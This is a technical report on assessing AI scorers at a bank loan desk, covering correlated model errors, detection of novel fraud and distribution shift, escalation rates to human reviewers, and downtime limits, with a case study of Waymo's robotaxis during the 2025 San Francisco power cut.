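Several papers from 2026 question what the multiple-choice figures mean. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) replaces the flat one-in-three baseline with one based on each pair of models' own answering habits. It covers only 46 questions, too few to settle the matter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24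 models followed the answer letter. But this pattern depended on one small model, and a smaller excess remained without it.

Some wrong options also attract more models than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the overlap between two models' wrong answers with how often other models choose the same wrong option. This helps a researcher judge whether two models are unusually alike. It matters less to the loan desk, because an error that nearly every model makes still lets a bad loan through. But a preference for answers labelled B has no equivalent in a loan file, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how much the models' errors overlap in the desk's own work.

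Tasks without answer letters also show strong overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. For N answers with correlation r, the number of independent answers that would be equally useful is:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Averaging 30 answers with a correlation of 0.591 would cancel out only as much error as averaging 1.65 independent answers. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the models' shared error, because removing the suspect questions changed it by only about 5%.

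In the programming study, Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference than changing the model. No combination beat the best single model, so a bank should test whether one better scorer would help more than two mediocre ones.

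In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini from earlier in 2026. The agents produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. In a million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of the failing programs made the same geometrical mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

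Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The researchers regard this as strong support for the method, but more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times. Voting works very well against one bad program. It helped much less with the shared mistake, which still made the worst groups of three fail 419 times. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so picking a good one would have worked as well as voting.

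### Testing two systems on the same cases

The assessor can't use an overlap figure from these studies in her own calculation, because overlap depends on which systems are paired and what work they do. She has to measure it on the loan desk's own applications.

1. She defines an error before she starts. For the scorers, it might be a decision that breaks the bank's lending rules. Whether a borrower repays would take years to find out.
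2. She draws a random sample of past applications and has experienced reviewers decide them without seeing what either scorer decided.
3. She runs both scorers on the whole sample and counts the errors of the first, the errors of the second, and the applications that both got wrong.
4. She multiplies the two error counts and divides by the number of applications. The result is the number of double errors to expect by chance.
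5. She compares this with the number she observed, first for the whole sample and then separately for routine and hard applications.

Suppose she tests 10,000 applications and each scorer gets 100 wrong. If the scorers erred independently, she should expect both to get the same application wrong about once (100 × 100 ÷ 10,000). If she finds 11 such cases, the errors are clearly not independent, and each scorer shares about 11% of its errors with the other. If the excess disappears when she analyzes routine and hard applications separately, uneven difficulty explains it. If it persists within each class, she should look for a shared model, shared data or differences in difficulty within the classes.

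She must not use a third AI model to supply the correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks other models' wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. Her count would then miss the errors that all three models share, which are the ones she is looking for. Checking only the applications on which the scorers disagree would also miss these shared errors.

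Reviewers' mistakes, by contrast, inflate the count. If a reviewer mislabels an application that both scorers got right, the application looks like a double error. If real double errors occur on 0.1% of applications, such mistakes on another 0.1% would double the count. A second reviewer should therefore recheck every apparent double error.

What counts as a joint failure also depends on what the second system is for. Suppose two document readers both misread an applicant's income. If the second reader is there to check the first, comparing their figures will show that something is wrong unless both give the same wrong figure. But if the second reader is a backup that takes over when the first is unavailable, any wrong figure it gives does harm. An evaluator should therefore record how often both readers are wrong and how often they give the same wrong figure.

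The main difficulty is the number of cases. The table shows how many double errors to expect when each scorer is wrong 1% of the time.

| Applications tested | Double errors if independent | Double errors with a 10% beta factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 11 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 32 |

A thousand applications are too few, because even with a 10% beta factor there is about a one-in-three chance of seeing no double errors. About 3,000 are enough for a rough test. If she treats two or more double errors as a warning, she will detect a 10% beta factor about 83% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. She needs more applications to estimate the rate reasonably well. With 11 double errors in 10,000 applications, the 95% range for the long-run count is roughly 5 to 20, so the beta factor could plausibly be from 5% to 20%.

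As a rule of thumb, if no double errors appear in n cases, their true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. For 3,000 applications, that is 0.1%, almost the rate that a 10% beta factor would produce.

The loan desk's reviewers have time for only 20 test cases a day, so 3,000 would take 150 working days. The assessor can save time by testing a higher proportion of hard applications. In the two-class example, 1,000 hard applications would contain about 17 double errors, while a random sample would need about 24,000 to contain as many. She then multiplies the double-error rate she finds among hard applications by 4%, their share of the total, and adds the much smaller contribution from routine ones. This works only for kinds of difficulty she already knows about, so she still needs separate tests on unfamiliar inputs.

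Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, as in software that lives depend on, no practical number of tests can justify assuming that two systems fail independently. In such cases, it is safer to assume that they can fail together and to plan for it.

The test also can't be used to study outages, because both scorers have to be running. To estimate how often outages coincide, the assessor can compare the two suppliers' incident records and calculate how much of their downtime overlapped. One morning like 3 September 2026 can dominate such a record, so a short history with no overlap is weak evidence that the suppliers are independent. If the dependency map shows that both scorers use provider X, she should assume that an outage at X will stop both, regardless of their error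 rates.

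## Testing whether new kinds of threat are noticed

The assessor tested the two scorers on past applications, which can't show how the loan desk would cope with a kind of fraud it has never received. High average accuracy doesn't show this either, because if 1 application in 10,000 is of a new kind and a scorer gets every one of those wrong, its overall accuracy drops by only 0.01 percentage points. She therefore has to test separately whether new kinds of threat are noticed.

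A case can be unfamiliar in several ways:

- In a new attack, somebody uses a method that was absent from the system's training data. A fraudster might forge payslips with a new image generator that leaves none of the usual traces.
- In a population shift, honest applicants come to differ from those the model learned from, perhaps because the bank has begun advertising to freelancers. Each application may look normal, so the change shows up only across many of them.
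- In a rare combination, every entry is ordinary but the entries seldom occur together. Plenty of applicants are 23 and plenty own a house outright, but few are both.

The right response also varies. The desk should block a new attack but serve freelancers properly, so a system that flagged every freelancer as suspicious would be failing too.

### A credit model that keeps answering on time

Silent degradation often starts with a population shift. Suppose the desk's scorer estimates each applicant's probability of default. Among salaried borrowers with a score of 5%, about 5 in 100 default, so the scorer is well calibrated for them. The bank then starts lending to freelancers, and 10 in 100 of those with the same score default. Once freelancers make up half of the loans with that score, the default rate on those loans is 7.5%, which is 50% higher than the bank planned for.

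The scorer still returns scores on time, so a limit on downtime can't detect the change. Shelby recommends that a firm decide in advance how much miscalibration counts as a failure. The loan desk could set its limit at a 6% default rate among loans with a predicted rate of 5%.

Some measures of accuracy also miss the problem. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested credit models on later loans than those they were trained on. The models ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before. But their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by nearly 0.05, probably because more of the later borrowers defaulted. A bank that tracked only the ranking would not have noticed that its loss estimates had become too low.

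The assessor should monitor the inputs, the calibration of the outputs, and the results of seeded test cases.

Inputs give the earliest warning, because the bank doesn't have to wait for borrowers to repay or default. Lenders often compare new applicants with old ones using the population stability index. For each group of applicants, they calculate:

(share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

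They then add up the results, and many treat a total below 0.1 as stable. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) used this index and other signals, without repayment records, to track a loan model trained on 2008 data. By 2018 the model's cumulative drift score had reached 26.74, above the alarm threshold of 20.

The index can miss growth in a small but important group. If the hard applications at the loan desk rise from 4% to 8% of the total, the index is only about 0.03, yet the rate at which both scorers err nearly doubles. The assessor should therefore track the share of each difficult group directly. Input monitoring can also miss a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. In a recession, for example, applicants may report the same incomes as before but default more often.

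To check calibration, she groups loans by predicted risk and compares each group's predicted and actual default rates. This measures the harm directly, but it can take a year or more. Missed first payments are an earlier, rougher sign.

Seeded test cases are applications with known correct answers that the bank puts into the live queue. Each carries a hidden mark so that no money goes out. They can quickly reveal a change in the model, such as a new version from the provider. But they cover only threats that somebody has thought of, and a small number of them is weak evidence. If the desk catches all of 30 seeded forgeries, it could still be missing up to about 10% of forgeries of that kind.

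### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

Some software tries to flag unfamiliar cases, for example by measuring how far a new case lies from past ones. If the measure accounts for how entries such as age and housing vary together, it can flag an application from a 23-year-old who owns a house outright, which separate limits on each entry would let through.

Distance-based detection fails when the model's internal description of a case omits what makes the case new. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method separated dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, because the classifier's training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*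 (2025) reports that distance-based methods work well on inputs far from the training data and less well on inputs close to it. This is a serious weakness against fraud, since a forger tries to make an application look as normal as possible.

Another method flags cases on which the model is uncertain, but a model can also be uncertain about familiar cases and confident about unfamiliar ones. A bank's model may be uncertain about a freelancer with irregular income even if the bank has lent to hundreds like her, yet confidently approve an applicant whose forged payslip shows a steady salary. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, uncertainty methods also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

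A bank can also run several models and flag the cases on which they disagree. This fails if the models share a blind spot or the input is hard for all of them. More training data doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues tested a related method that compares many plausible versions of one model, and found that as the training data grew, the versions became more alike and the method got worse at spotting unfamiliar images.

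A developer could instead train the model on examples that belong to none of the classes it should recognise. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The model then correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the classes it was trained to recognise. Likewise, training a fraud model on last year's forgeries will help most with forgeries that resemble them.

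Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on ordinary classifiers are unsound in principle. Their evidence comes mostly from images, and these detectors may still catch some new frauds. But the bank shouldn't assume that a case is familiar because no alarm sounded.

### What false alarms cost

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when new threats are rare. Suppose 1 application in 10,000 is a novel fraud, and the detector flags 90% of novel frauds and 1% of ordinary applications.

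| Per 10,000 applications | Novel frauds | Ordinary applications |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 9,999 |
| Alarms | 0.9 | About 100 |

About 0.9 of every 100.9 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. At 400 applications a day, the loan desk would get four alarms a day and a real one about every four weeks. The reviewers have time for four more cases a day, but they may stop looking carefully after a hundred false alarms.

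Catching more frauds would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught every novel fraud, that share would be only 1 in 101. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 1 in 12 if detection stayed at 90%, but a detector with a stricter threshold usually misses more frauds.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In one set-up in *Jev-IDS* (2026), a detector caught every novel network attack, but only 59.8% of its alarms were for real attacks. That share would be lower on a live network if attacks were rarer there than in the test.

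Fraudsters often repeat a method that works, which makes them easier to catch. If a gang sent ten similar forgeries in a day, the detector would flag about nine of them on top of the usual four false alarms. False alarms alone should reach 12 in a day only about once in three years. The assessor should therefore have someone watch the daily count and look for alarms that resemble one another.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks on a network

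Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured how well four models detect familiar and unfamiliar cyber attacks. He first trained them to spot attacks in a standard set of network traffic, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. He then removed one category of attack from the training data, retrained the models and counted how many attacks of that category they caught. He did this for each of six categories. The table gives the share of attacks each model caught.

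| Model | Known attacks | Altered versions of known attacks (worst case) | Categories absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and the other two models are neural networks. A buyer could not have distinguished the four by their results on known attacks.

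Zaro had planned to use the altered attacks in place of new ones, and added the missing categories only to check that this was reasonable. It was not, because an altered attack stays close to the original. A vendor who tests only small variations will therefore greatly overstate how well the product handles new attacks.

The averages also hide large differences between categories. All four models caught every attack in one category left out of training, floods of traffic from many computers, probably because it resembled another kind of flood still in the training data. XGBoost caught only about 10% of port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for ways in. The random forest caught over 80% of port scans in two of its five training runs and about a quarter in the other three, although only the random sampling and starting settings had changed. A model that does well in one test may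 therefore do much worse after retraining.

Two detectors trained only on harmless traffic, which flagged anything that looked different from it, did even worse, catching 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average. Harmless traffic includes many oddities, and at a 1% false-alarm rate these detectors flag an attack only if it looks more unusual than 99% of harmless traffic.

A second dataset showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps for the tree models. Both datasets are public benchmarks, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a real network or loan desk.

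Testing on later traffic exposed much less of the weakness, because that traffic contained the same categories of attack. When Zaro trained three of the models on earlier traffic, they still caught 96% to 99.8% of known attacks in later traffic. Fraud can change faster. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a fraud model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks frauds above other transactions, fell from 0.925 to 0.537 on data from a later period. Some of that drop probably came from the lower share of frauds in the later data, which makes a high score harder to reach. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that retraining slowed the decline of fraud detectors but didn't stop it.

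### Cases where the machine did better

Weather forecasting offers a large test of how automated systems handle unusual cases, since somewhere breaks a local record almost every day. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with a leading European model that solves equations of physics. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better on average. But on more than 160,000 local heat records in 2020, the physics model did better at almost every forecast range, and the AI models' errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

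Two papers in October 2026 challenged this result. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that the AI models in the comparison had learned to predict the average of all likely outcomes, which will usually fall short of a record. The physics model produced one possible outcome, which could be extreme. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of outcomes. Every forecast in the physics ensemble was too low for 39–45% of heat records in 2022, compared with 9–17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction brought the physics ensemble down to 9–16%, but the AI systems still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

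Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond the record* that AI ensembles kept their lead for record heat and cold, though it shrank for the more extreme wind records. When they re-examined older single forecasts, changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking. An assessor should therefore define an unfamiliar case and choose the source of correct answers before the test, and include ordinary cases so that false alarms count.

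The weather results are consistent with Zaro's because a record heatwave is an extreme version of something the models had seen many times, while the missing attacks were of a different kind.

LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that the AI system DeepRare ranked the correct rare disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for physicians. But these diseases were already known, and DeepRare draws on more than 40 specialised tools and up-to-date knowledge sources. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* recommends keeping whole diseases out of the training data to measure how well models diagnose diseases that are new to them.

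People and software can also catch different cases. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared the two on mammograms of 454 cancers.

| | Radiologists caught it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software caught it | 205 | 66 |
| Software missed it | 38 | 145 |

The software caught 59.7% of the cancers and the radiologists caught 53.5%, but together they caught 68%. The researchers could count the 145 cancers that both missed only because other methods, such as ultrasound, had found them. A bank likewise can't count the frauds that everyone missed unless it planted them or they came to light later.

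### Running the test at the loan desk

The assessor can combine these methods in one procedure.

1. She asks the scorer's vendor to retrain a copy without one known category of fraud, such as forged payslips, and counts how many of those frauds the copy flags. She repeats this for each category, with several training runs. If the vendor refuses, she uses frauds that first appeared after the model's training ended.
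2. She tests the model on later periods. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) provides a template: train on loans from before 2010, then test on each year from 2010 to 2018. Shuffling the dates would let the model learn from the future. She also sets the alarm threshold before looking at the later data.
3. She asks outsiders, such as another bank's fraud team, to design new cases. They should know the goal, such as getting a loan with a false income, but not the desk's rules. Their set should include population shifts and rare combinations as well as attacks.
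4. She mixes these cases with ordinary applications and gives the same set to the reviewers and the software separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used this kind of separation: two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, which they received only at a later meeting.
5. For each kind of threat, she records how many cases both caught, only the reviewers caught, only the software caught, and neither caught. She counts the false alarms of each in the same way.

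Breaking results down by kind of threat can show which threats people should check and which AI should check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used such a breakdown to suggest sending technical threats to AI and attempts at social manipulation to people.

Suppose the outsiders plant 50 forged applications and the reviewers catch 35 of them (70%). With so few cases, the reviewers' true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. The 70% figure also overstates what the desk would catch on an ordinary day, because the reviewers see every application in the trial but normally see only those that the scorer escalates. If the scorer escalates 20% of the new forgeries and the reviewers catch 70% of those, the desk catches only 14%. The RR score has only a yes-or-no field for novel threats, so the assessor should record the 14% beside whichever answer she gives.

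## Reading the escalation rate

The loan desk's reviewers can catch a new kind of forgery only if the scorer sends it to them. The escalation rate therefore affects what they see as well as how much work they have. The desk's rate is 20%, but a desk with that rate could be safe or dangerous.

### How a system decides to hand over a case

Automated systems commonly escalate cases for one of these reasons:

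- Confidence threshold: the system estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and passes the case to a person if the estimate is below a set level.
- Rule: the system passes on every case of a certain kind, such as every loan above £50,000, however confident it is.
- Request: an applicant asks for a person to look at her case.

The desk should log why each application was escalated, because the rate can rise for different reasons. If more applicants ask for a person, they may have lost trust in the software. If more applications exceed £50,000, the customers have changed, and the scorer may be working as well as before.

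Raising the confidence threshold prevents errors but gives reviewers more work. Suppose the scorer would get four of the day's 400 applications wrong if it decided them all. The table shows what might happen as the bank raises the threshold, assuming reviewers correct every error they receive.

| Escalation rate | Cases for reviewers each day | Wrong decisions left each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4.0 |
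| 10% | 40 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 80 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 160 | 0.8 |

The first 40 reviews prevent two errors, or one for every 20 reviews. The next 40 prevent one error for every 50 reviews. Going from 80 reviews to 160 prevents only one for every 200 added reviews, because the scorer would have got most of the added cases right. It would also exceed the reviewers' capacity of 100.

The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. A review is worthwhile when:

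chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a review costs £20 and a wrong decision costs £1,000, the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review once the chance of error is above 2%, so the scorer should escalate any case on which it is less than 98% confident. This works only if the scorer's confidence is well calibrated. An overconfident scorer will keep cases that it should hand over, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs will catch only some of them.

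### What high and low rates can mean

A high escalation rate may mean the automation is weak and people are doing much of its work. It may also mean the system hands over the right cases, which keeps the reviewers in practice. A low rate may mean the system is very good, or that it assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

To tell these apart, the assessor needs the error rate among cases the system did not escalate, and the share of escalations that people overturn. A reviewer overturns an escalation when her decision differs from the one the system would have made. The desk therefore has to record the system's provisional decision, preferably where the reviewer can't see it.

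The figures below are invented, except that the second row follows from the loan desk's threshold table.

| What the desk has | Escalation rate | Escalations overturned | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak automation | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Accurate confidence | 20% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Competent automation | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Overconfident automation | 2% | 10% | 2% |

A manager who looked only at escalated cases could not tell the competent system from the overconfident one. But at 400 applications a day, the overconfident system would make about eight wrong decisions a day that no person saw, while the competent one would make about two a week.

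Comparing the two error figures also shows whether the threshold picks out the applications the scorer is more likely to get wrong. At the loan desk it does, because the scorer would have been wrong on 3.5% of the cases it escalated, about nine times its error rate on the rest. If both figures were 1%, the threshold would be no better than choosing cases for review at random. If reviewers overturn almost none of the escalated cases, the scorer may be escalating needlessly, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them.

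The error rate among the rest takes the most effort to measure, because nobody normally looks at those cases again. Repayment records can't show which refusals were wrong, because refused applicants never get a loan to repay. The assessor should therefore have reviewers recheck a random sample of the scorer's own decisions, including refusals, with the same blinding as in her test of the two scorers. At 20 cases a day, a sample of 300 would take 15 working days. She should expect about one error in the sample at the loan desk's rate, or about six if the scorer were as overconfident as the one in the table.

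She should repeat the check whenever the escalation rate falls. A vendor can halve the rate overnight by lowering the threshold, and the drop will look like progress in a report that shows only the rate.

### When many cases escalate for the same reason

An average rate also conceals how bad the worst days are. On an ordinary day, 80 escalated applications reach reviewers who can handle 100. Suppose that a large employer changes the layout of its payslips, the document reader's confidence drops, and the escalation rate rises to 60%. The queue then grows by:

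400 × 60% − 100 = 140 cases a day

By the end of the first day, a newly escalated application has 140 others ahead of it, which is 1.4 days of work. That wait exceeds the desk's 24-hour downtime tolerance, even though every system is running. After five days, 700 cases are waiting.

Recovery is slower still. When the rate returns to 20%, the reviewers can handle only 20 cases a day beyond the new arrivals, so they need 35 working days, or seven weeks, to clear the backlog from one bad week. The desk can't absorb even a modest rise for long, because its queue grows once the rate passes 25%.

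The episode would barely change the yearly average. If the rate is 60% on five working days out of 250 and 20% on the others, the average is 20.8%. The assessor should therefore record the peak daily and hourly rates as well as the average.

Staffing slightly above the average works well when cases escalate for unrelated reasons. If each application had an independent 20% chance of escalation, the daily total would average 80 with a standard deviation of 8, and it would exceed 100 on fewer than one day in 100. Chance alone would almost never produce 240. A few quiet years of records would give a manager little evidence about what happens when one cause affects most applications at once, even though the manager could reasonably conclude from them that the desk has plenty of reviewers.

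Sharing staff between desks has the same weakness. Suppose ten such desks pool their reviewers, who can together handle 1,000 cases a day. If one desk's rate rises to 60%, the total is 960, which the pool can handle. If the new payslip layout affects all ten desks, the total is 2,400. Pooling then gives no benefit, because every desk needs the spare reviewers on the same day.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

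Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. In a filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) explained that the car then waits until somebody answers. Workers usually answer promptly.

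The timeline combines Waymo's filing with the city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals were dark, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and answers slowed |
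| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city received the most reports of incidents involving driverless cars |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, so the total overstates the effect of the delayed confirmations.

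Most crossings went well. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and it blamed the delays on a "concentrated spike" in requests. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

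Waymo's staffing shows how a shared cause could overwhelm its remote workers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, which may be enough when cars in different places need help for different reasons. But if all 829 cars in the affected area had sent a request at once, each of the 70 workers would have had about 12 to answer, on top of requests from other cities.

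More staff might not have solved the whole problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which could have stopped some cars from reaching a remote worker. Waymo's filing attributes the slow answers to the number of requests, but it is unclear how much lost connections contributed.

People who phoned Waymo for help also had to wait. SFMTA reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One city employee was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It concedes its records were not designed to measure this, and that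 the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

On 8 June 2025, during an earlier city emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Those calls were a small early sign of how the company's human backup would perform when many people needed it at once.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo traced the confirmation requests to precautionary rules it adopted early on, when it had fewer cars. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests.

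The alert should help, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. But the city received most of its reports after the suspension, so stopping new rides did not clear the streets immediately. The dark signals could have served as an even earlier warning, since they had been out for about five hours before requests surged.

Marking a region replaces many separate human checks with one decision that applies to every car there. That removes the queue but creates a new way for the cars to fail together. If staff mark the wrong area, or the cars misjudge some kind of dark junction, no remote worker will be checking each crossing. The company's record of more than 7,000 crossings suggests this is a reasonable trade, although people had confirmed some of those crossings.

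California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, has since tightened its rules. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically direct driverless cars to clear an area. The 30-second limit applies to these calls, but not to the cars' own requests to remote workers.

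The CPUC has mostly requested information. Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the commission cited the power cut and asked for details of how Waymo handles emergencies. It approved the company's updated passenger safety plan in August, after Waymo had supplied material on service disruptions, according to Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area, but when will it start?*. San Francisco had asked for compulsory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, lists issues including airports and permits, but not stoppages or emergency plans. The proceeding remains open.

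Outsiders still can't calculate the escalation rate. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stoppages as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the number three weeks later. US senator Ed Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote workers intervene, and none disclosed it, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. A city that counts the stopped cars on its streets therefore still can't tell how close the remote staff are to their limit.

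### Fleet-wide trouble in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan (Reuters, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Some passengers were stuck for hours (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Police suspected a system failure, so the case looks more like an outage than a surge in escalations. The effect on the streets was similar, because in both cities cars that could not continue became obstacles.

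San Francisco had trouble again on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). At one junction, robotaxis lined up behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", but we can't tell from that whether its remote staff were overloaded. Marking areas without power would not have helped with a traffic jam, so a remedy for one shared cause of failure may not work for another.

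Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake of driving on when they should have stopped. In November 2026 the DMV barred them from California's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. In one incident, three of them entered the same closed section of road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In June, Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software sometimes failed to recognise such zones. A car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help with it, so the escalation rate can be low even when cars are making this mistake. Cutting requests would have eased the jam in December 2025, but it would not make road workers safer.

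### An alert for the loan desk

The loan desk can copy Waymo's alert. If 50 applications arrive in an hour, about 10 normally escalate. An alert set at 20 escalations an hour would go off by chance about twice a year. If the escalation rate rose to 60%, the alert would almost certainly go off within the first hour.

The desk also needs to decide in advance what to do when that happens. Someone should read a few of the new escalations to see whether they have a common cause. If the cause is a harmless change of payslip layout, one correction to the document reader could clear most of the queue. But the same pattern could come from a gang using one forged template, and a blanket approval would let every forgery through. Until the desk knows the cause, it should leave those applications in the queue, tell the applicants to expect a delay, and have the reviewers start with the most urgent of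 the others.

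## Setting a downtime tolerance and testing how fast harm grows

Leaving applications in the queue is safe only while the applicants can wait without harm. The loan desk has a downtime tolerance of 24 hours, but that figure came from a worked example, so the assessor has to check that it suits the desk's own applicants. She also has to find out whether a 30-hour outage would be slightly worse than a 24-hour one or many times worse, because the tolerance alone doesn't show this.

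### Three kinds of time limit

Continuity planners usually call the downtime tolerance the maximum tolerable downtime. According to Snedaker in *Understanding security risk management*, it applies to a business function, such as deciding loan applications.

The recovery time objective covers a single system. Packt's *Recovery objectives*, a textbook chapter, defines it as the longest an application can be unavailable before the business suffers materially. Engineers treat it as their repair deadline. It should be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because repairing a system doesn't immediately restore the service. If the loan desk must resume making decisions within 24 hours, the engineers might need the scorer running within 16, leaving eight hours to check the data and start on the waiting applications.

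UK financial regulators require firms to set a broader limit, the impact tolerance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) defines it as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important service, measured by a length of time and any other relevant metrics.

| Limit | What it covers | Possible limit for the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tolerable downtime | A business function | Decisions resume within 24 hours |
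| Recovery time objective | A system the function needs | The scorer runs again within 16 hours |
| Impact tolerance | A service to outside customers | No more than 24 hours at under half the normal volume |

The volume in the last row matters to the loan desk. If the software stops and the reviewers carry on, they decide 100 of the 400 daily applications. The bank could claim that the desk never went down if the limit counted only hours without service. The impact tolerance in the table also counts the time the reviewers work alone, because 25% of normal volume is less than half.

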